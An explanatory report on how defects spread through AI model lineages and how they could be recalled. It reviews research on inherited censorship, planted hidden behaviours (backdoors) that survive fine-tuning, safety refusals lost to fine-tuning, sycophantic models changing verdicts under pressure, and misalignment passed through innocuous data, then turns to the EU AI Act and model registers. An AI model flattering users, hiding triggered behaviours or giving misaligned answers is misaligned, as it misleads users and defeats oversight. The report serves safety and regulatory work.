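Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, leaving out any that other developers' models treated as unsafe. They then gave the same prompts to R1's relatives:

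| Model | Relation to R1 | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Earlier model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776 | R1 after further training by the company Perplexity | 0% |

DeepSeek trained the distilled models on about 800,000 examples, probably few of which contained censored answers. But distillation can pass the censorship on. When the researchers deliberately included some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan in a Qwen model's training data, that model learned to censor too.

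Perplexity had tried to remove the defect using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. The researchers found no failures in 10,030 test prompts, which is a strong result, but it applies only to similar prompts and to the copy they tested.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used a program that searches for topics a model refuses and uses each one it finds to look for related ones. They found that the 70-billion-weight distilled model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and protests, among other subjects. The same model had censored only 0.15% of its answers to the fixed prompts.

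In tests, the 8-bit compressed copy of Perplexity's corrected version of that distilled model refused ten groups of topics, while the full-precision version refused none of them. Perplexity had checked the full-precision model but was running the compressed one for its customers, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. A host that compresses a corrected model should therefore test the compressed copy before telling customers that the defect is gone.

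### Hidden behaviours and lost safeguards

Some defects appear only under a rare condition, so a model with one can behave normally in almost every conversation. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied 12 models with such hidden behaviours, six based on Google's Gemma and six on Qwen. After a short round of fine-tuning on harmless examples, the average rate at which the behaviour appeared under its condition fell from 99.5% to 69.3% for the Gemma models and from 99.1% to 65.4% for the Qwen models.

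The averages describe few of the models. The standard deviations were 42 and 45 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with these averages, so most models must have either kept the behaviour almost completely or nearly lost it. A recall notice that read "fine-tuning reduces the fault by about a third" would mislead nearly every reader.

Even fine-tuning designed to displace a hidden behaviour often fails. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), it erased about 56% of the behaviours over 115 experiments. Kim and colleagues had more success with a direct edit to the weights, which reduced the averages to 1.7% and 5.0%, but whoever makes the edit has to know the condition first. (Researchers had put all these behaviours there on purpose, and accidental defects may be easier or harder to remove.)

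Fine-tuning can also remove useful behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. They used two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions, then tested the fine-tuned versions on 440 unsafe requests. With both models and both datasets, the fine-tuned versions complied with substantially more of the requests than the originals did.

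The amount of damage depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that determines random choices during training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of the unsafe requests and the model from another complied with 82%. The second model complied with about 40 more requests than the first, yet their documentation would look identical, so a test of one can't show that the other is free of the defect.

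Training Meta's model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. The researchers concluded that the new content mattered more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

### The same weakness on different questions

Two models can inherit the same general weakness and fail on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 training checkpoints from 30 lines of open models for sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o. In each test, the model sees a short moral story and a verdict that it has supposedly just given. A user then disagrees without offering any new evidence, and the researchers measure how much more likely the model is to change the verdict than it is after a neutral remark.

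In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user applied pressure, the chance that a model called Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, which comes from the same Llama 3.1 base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

In most of the lines, models already gave in to users before post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Post-training somewhat changed how often they gave in, but it largely determined which questions they gave in on. To show this, the researchers listed the fifth of the questions on which each model was most sensitive to pressure. For Tülu-3 70B, 90% of the questions on the list from its own previous training stage were also on its final list. The figure was 50% for another model from the same base, and would be 20% for a random list.

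*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also found that models' cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. It swapped the fine-tuning data of two base models and compared 32 biases, such as a tendency to judge an option by how someone words it. The developer of a sycophantic base model should therefore warn everyone who built on it, but a list of questions that one derived model gets wrong may miss half of the questions on which another does worst.

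### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a defect from another model's output even if nothing in the output looks wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing everything but numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

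The researchers repeated the experiment with a GPT-4.1 teacher that gave hostile and dangerous answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions such as "hey I feel bored", compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained on worked solutions to school maths problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

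The trait passed reliably from a teacher model to a student model only when both came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, could pass traits to each other, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller "mini" and "nano" versions could not.

Some mathematics helps explain this. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T from the common starting point. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ_T. A student that starts from the same weights, and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, changes its weights by

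Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T

where α is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ_T · Δ_S = α |JΔ_T|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless JΔ_T is zero. The subject of the training data doesn't matter. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the square would no longer appear. (The argument covers only one small step, while real training takes many, so it makes the experiments less surprising without guaranteeing their results.)

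Later work confirms the effect in some models but not others. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Mistral's Ministral. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another open model, OLMo, in either direction. But according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), recent experiments achieved transfer between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. The cause is also in dispute, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training adapters.

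If the effect is at all common outside the laboratory, a recall has to trace training data as well as weights. If a company fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers from a faulty version of GPT-4o, a search by base model would miss the new model. The company couldn't rule out the defect by showing that it had filtered the answers, because Cloud and colleagues also filtered theirs and still found the effect.

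A record of the training data would need to name the models that wrote it, and perhaps also those that graded it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi passed a trait to a student model through a judge model's scores, although the student saw nothing the judge had written. The student may also end up with a different defect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used favourite colours as the traits, and some students took on a different colour more strongly than the teacher model's. A test for the teacher's exact defect could miss such a change.

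### Defects that begin with fine-tuning

The hostile GPT-4.1 teacher had itself become faulty through fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had trained it on code with security holes, as in an earlier study, and it began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The reason for the insecure code seems to matter, because the same code did not produce a misaligned model when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

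*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of safeguards. A model that has lost its safeguards helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

Emergent misalignment may be less common than the first experiments suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. But in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), early stopping removed the defect in one model and only suppressed it in another.

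The result can also depend on details a company might not think to record. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

The base model still somewhat influences where the defect appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the base model's internal activity on questions to partly predict which ones would get bad answers after fine-tuning.

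For a defect of this kind, a search by base model would return many unaffected models, because their owners used other training data. It would be more useful to look for everyone who fine-tuned on the same dataset, starting with those who used the same base.

### How many prompts a test needs

The owner of a derived model can test it for the defect named in the recall notice. If the defect shows in a share p of suitable prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

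(1 − p)ⁿ

For a defect that shows in 1% of prompts, 300 prompts miss it with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Share of suitable prompts that show the defect | Chance that 300 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

At a failure rate of 0.01%, the 300-prompt test is almost useless, but a service that handles a million suitable prompts a day would still produce about 100 faulty answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports rates this low, with harmful answers to some questions appearing only after 10,000 or more attempts.

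A test large enough for the base model may be too small for its descendants. If fine-tuning reduced a defect's rate from 10% to 0.1%, a tester using the 29 prompts that were enough for the base model would miss it 97% of the time. With the distilled R1 model that censored 0.15% of its answers, a tester who used 300 of the 10,030 prompts, chosen at random, would see no censorship nearly two times in three.

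The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the 300 prompts count as only 30. The chance of missing a 1% defect is then 74%.

Testing is much harder when nobody knows which prompts can reveal the defect. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in 1% of questions about children's medicines, and one in 500 questions in a general test is about children's medicines. The defect then appears in 0.002% of the test's questions, so the tester needs about 150,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding it. A test with no questions about children's medicines won't find the defect, however many prompts it includes.

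*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that can reduce the amount of testing. The method scores how close the model comes to failing on each test question, using a continuous scale instead of counting only actual failures. It then extrapolates from the worst scores to predict failures among up to a thousand times as many questions. The test questions must still resemble real use.

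The other method is to train an *introspection adapter*, which makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. This would be ideal for a fault whose trigger is unknown, but *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapters' success rate on eight fine-tuned models ranged from zero to 100%.

### Which models to test first

Testing every model on Hugging Face with 300 prompts would take about 600 million requests. If IBM's Granite 3.1 proved faulty, testing its 146 known descendants would take 43,800 requests. Lineage makes testing manageable by narrowing it to the models that may have inherited the defect, much as weld dates helped doctors decide which heart valves to worry about.

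Knowing the base model can also improve the tests. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* mentions a method that uses the base model's weights to detect hidden behaviours and works less well without them.

A single confirmed failure is enough to show that a model still has the defect, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If all 146 Granite descendants had the defect and failed on 1% of prompts, about seven would still pass. Their owners could run more prompts if they know how to look for the defect. If it appears only under an unknown condition, a derived model should stay on the list of suspect models however many tests it has passed, and the safest correction is to repeat the fine-tuning on a sound base model.

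## The EU AI Act's recall duty and proposals for a register of models

The EU AI Act will oblige some companies to tell their customers about a defect in an AI product rather than fix it quietly. The duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device. If a system breaks the Act's rules, its provider, usually the company that sells it under its own name, will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider will also have to inform the deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

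### Dates and exemptions

The recall duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments did little except give more time.

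| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Registration of high-risk systems and reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Logs and recall for hiring tools and other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs and recall for AI in medical devices and some other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The second row is "on paper" because the Omnibus did not change those duties but postponed Article 6, the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to register or report on.

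Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A single sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same type and model too. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the recall duty for years, much as implants sold under the older European directives need no card. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.)

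The exemption could discourage repairs. If replacing a faulty base model counts as a significant change, a provider that replaces it takes on all the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply either way.

### Logs and the recall itself

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That list includes the time of each use and the database searched, but not the model version. A provider could reasonably conclude that its logs don't need the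 snapshot's identifier, although a recall would depend on it.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A company could therefore still prove in 2037 which model it sold in 2028, long after deleting the logs showing whom the model had assessed.

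Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 20*, the recall duty applies as soon as a provider has reason to consider that its system doesn't conform to the Act. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means taking out of service the copies that deployers already have. The provider must act immediately and inform its distributors and, "where applicable", the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

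The provider can inform only the deployers it knows about. The articles on providers' duties require a procedure for communicating with customers but no list of deployers. A company that sells subscriptions has such a list anyway, but one that sells through distributors may know only the distributors, as implant makers often know only the hospitals.

The Act also requires deployers who suspect a risk to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. Their reports could help a provider discover a fault that its own tests missed, as reports of broken struts did for the heart valve.

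### The EU database and incident reports

Providers must enter most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the required fields, including the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it. A status field can show that the provider has recalled the system.

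The provider's entry lists the member states where the system is available, but not the deployers. Public authorities that use a high-risk system register separately and link to the provider's entry, so a regulator could find them through that entry. Private employers don't have to register.

The EU database has no field for the base model. If a fault turned up in a model behind 20 hiring tools, the database could show the status of each tool but not which tools used the model. Similarly, a company that puts its own name on someone else's system becomes the provider and has to register, but the form has no field for the system's earlier name, a link that American rules require for relabeled medical devices.

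Under *Article 49*, the database also has restricted sections, for example for police and migration systems, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A journalist or a rejected asylum seeker therefore couldn't use the public database to check whether a provider had recalled a system used at the border. Member states register critical infrastructure systems themselves.

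Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for some cases. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. The two periods total up to 22 days, more than five times as long as the flattering version of GPT-4o was in full service. The reports are better suited to faults that develop slowly, or to connecting incidents in different countries.

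On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published a draft reporting template and guidance on serious AI incidents. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the aims. An authority that received reports about three different hiring tools could notice that they shared a base model, but only if the providers named it.

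If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the system. In 2026 the EU gave the office the power to order such a company to keep all the data the office considers necessary for an investigation. An early order could save logs that the company would otherwise delete after six months.

### General-purpose models and companies that fine-tune them

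The recall duty in Article 20 applies to high-risk systems. Separate rules cover a general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini, which is a component of many systems. Its developer must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

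The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to these duties. Its documentation form has fields for the model's name and versions, evidence of authenticity such as a hash, and any earlier models the developer built it from. A recall of a base model would need much the same information. But developers don't have to publish the completed forms, and the European Parliament points out that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

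A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a company fine-tunes it on ten million, the company would need about 500,000 times as much data to reach the threshold, because the computing power used to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens.

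Cursor is a rare example of a company above the threshold. If only a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, then Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, which is nine times the threshold.

The test for becoming the provider of a high-risk system is different and doesn't involve computing power. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

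- puts its own name on a high-risk system, 
- modifies such a system substantially, or 
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. 

An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could become a provider by writing a system prompt, without changing any weights.

The original company then stops being the provider of that system. Since the 2026 amendments, it has had an explicit duty to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". But it can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The provision refers to the provider of an AI *system*, so it may not cover a company that supplies only a model through an API.

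Article 25 requires a model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to have a written agreement that specifies the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The parties decide the details, and the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

### A fault in a hiring tool

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a software company launches a hiring tool built on another developer's model. It sells the tool to 300 employers, 12 of them public authorities. On 1 December the developer discovers that the snapshot behind the tool gives lower scores to CVs that mention a career break, which puts mothers at a disadvantage.

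| Notice | What requires it |
|---|---|
| From the developer to the software company | Mainly their contract |
| From the software company to the employers | Article 20 |
| From the software company to the authorities | Article 20 if the tool presents a risk, and Article 73 if there has been a serious incident |
| From the employers to rejected applicants | No duty in Article 20 |

A software company's duty to recall its tool begins only when it has reason to think that the tool breaks the rules, so it matters how soon the company learns of a fault in the underlying model. The model's developer has to keep its documentation up to date and make it available, but a new paragraph in a long document is easy to miss. A good contract would require the developer to send a warning within a fixed time and name the affected snapshot. Without such a term, the software company may learn of the fault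 from the news.

If the software company buys access through an inference host, the warning has to pass through two contracts. A company that downloaded the weights is even harder to reach. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Taken literally, the Act requires an agreement between companies that may never have been in contact, like Alibaba and Airbnb. A licence is arguably a written agreement, but standard ones such as Apache 2.0 contain no promise to warn anyone about faults.

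Once the software company has the warning, it can correct the tool on its own servers and write to all 300 employers. A regulator using the EU database could find only the 12 employers that are public authorities, or 4% of the total.

The employers would then have to find the applicants. If each employer assessed 200 people a month, the tool assessed 540,000 in nine months. Employers and providers that kept logs for only six months would no longer have them for the first 180,000. The logs for the other 360,000 are useful even if they don't include the snapshot's identifier, because the software company knows that it used the same snapshot throughout.

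The Act requires employers to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, but doesn't clearly require employers to tell them if the system later turns out to be faulty. Applicants may have a claim under discrimination law, but they first have to suspect that something went wrong, as women with PIP implants had to.

### Proposals for registers and identifiers

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Model Registries* that each country keep a register of its most powerful AI models. They argue that governments depend on whatever developers choose to tell them, while makers of food, drugs and chemicals have to register. The register would include a unique name for each version, its release date, its status (such as "recalled") and the developer's emergency contact details.

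To limit paperwork, the proposal groups versions of a model into families. A developer would complete a full new entry if, for example, a version used 20% more computing power in training than any earlier member of its family. For smaller updates, the developer would usually report only the version's name. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have required only a name, but even that would have helped, because OpenAI gave users no name for it.

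The register would identify model versions but seldom where they are deployed. Naming "major model clients" would be optional, partly because developers consider client lists sensitive. However, the proposal would require companies that use a powerful model to check that it is registered, and with a small addition, the same check could warn them of a recall.

The example thresholds would leave out many models. A general model would qualify for the register if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations or 10¹⁴ tokens, or if it used at least 10¹² weights at a time. The thresholds are lower for models trained in dangerous fields such as biological weapons. A small model that ranks job applicants would not meet any of these thresholds, no matter how many employers used it.

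In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined the FDA's methods and recommended that developers of foundation models should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe, with approval at set points and monitoring after release. It cited the FDA's long experience of judging new and complex products whose makers know far more about them than the regulator does. An approval could identify a version if it named the exact snapshot. To find deployments, the regulator would also need reports from the companies that build on the model.

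In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues went further and proposed identifiers for single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compared these to aircraft identifiers, which can refer to one particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about others of the same kind. They pointed out that when a system malfunctions, people may not know whom to investigate or ask to shut it down. They thought identifiers most worthwhile where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments.

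Such an identifier would be a real equivalent of a serial number. But to be useful in a recall, it has to lead to the model snapshot and the deployer, because a list of a million chat sessions doesn't help if nobody can sort it by model.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes what developers can do after they find that a model is dangerous. They could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. The paper recommends preparing these measures in advance and getting customers to accept them, because a developer may hesitate to cut off a customer in an emergency. It proposes no central register and covers only models that developers control through an API or something similar.

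| System or proposal | Identifies versions | Identifies deployments |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | The AI system, but not its base model | Only those of public authorities |
| National register | Yes, above the thresholds | Only if client lists become compulsory |
| FDA-style approval | Yes, if the approval names the snapshot | Only with reports from other companies |
| Identifiers for instances | Yes, if linked to the snapshot | Yes |
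| Deployment corrections | Through the developer's own records | Those the developer controls |

China has tried parts of these ideas. It announced a register of algorithms in 2021, and McKernon and colleagues say the register's main purpose is to manage the effect of AI on public opinion. In January 2025 the Chinese internet regulator told companies with apps built on a registered model to display the model's name and filing number. This would help in a recall because it shows customers which model an app is built on, information that Cursor left out of its announcement. But a filing number may cover several snapshots of a model.

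In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law passed that September requires large developers to publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it has no recall procedure like the one for medical devices. Britain had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025.

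### Objections to a register

Small companies may not have the staff to complete the forms. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting only information that has a clear use. The European Union also lets smaller companies use simplified technical documentation. But exempting small companies altogether would leave out many of the businesses that build hiring tools and medical assistants. It would be better to ask them for a few details, such as the name of the product, the base snapshot and an address for urgent notices. Software can copy the snapshot's name from the model's response, so keeping this information up to date should take little work.

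Privacy is a stronger objection to recording individual sessions than to recording which companies use a model. A record of each conversation could reveal who asked for medical advice and when, even without the text, whereas a record that a hospital uses a certain model reveals nothing about its patients. The register can list only deployers, with each deployer keeping its own list of the people affected. Implant recalls in Europe usually work this way, and in both cases the list may be lost if the organisation holding it closes.

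Developers may also worry about trade secrets. Cursor evidently preferred not to advertise its base model, and competitors could use a public list of customers to target their sales. A regulator could keep these fields confidential and forward notices itself. For example, it could have sent Cursor a warning about Kimi without telling anyone else. The bank whose programmers used Composer 2 would still have depended on Cursor to pass the warning on, so confidentiality works only if each company has a duty to inform its own customers.

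A central register would also attract attackers, because a list of everyone who runs a model with a security flaw would show them whom to attack. McKernon and colleagues want the register to be confidential and secure, but governments have lost sensitive databases before. A safer design would leave customer lists with developers and hosts, and publish only the identifiers of faulty snapshots for deployers to compare with their own records. Attackers could then not steal a complete list from the regulator, but the regulator could not calculate what share of deployments had responded. That drawback is probably acceptable for most faults. For a very dangerous one, the regulator could ask the developers and hosts for their lists.

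None of these designs gives a developer control over people who have downloaded the weights. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that open models may need stricter safety checks before release. A register could still help with hosts and with companies that sell products, since a regulator can locate and fine them. It would do little about someone who runs a model on a computer at home, or a company that uses one internally and never reports it.

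European law already makes some allowance for this in another context. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The provider must also correct reported misuse. In explaining the ban, the European Union accepts that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source.
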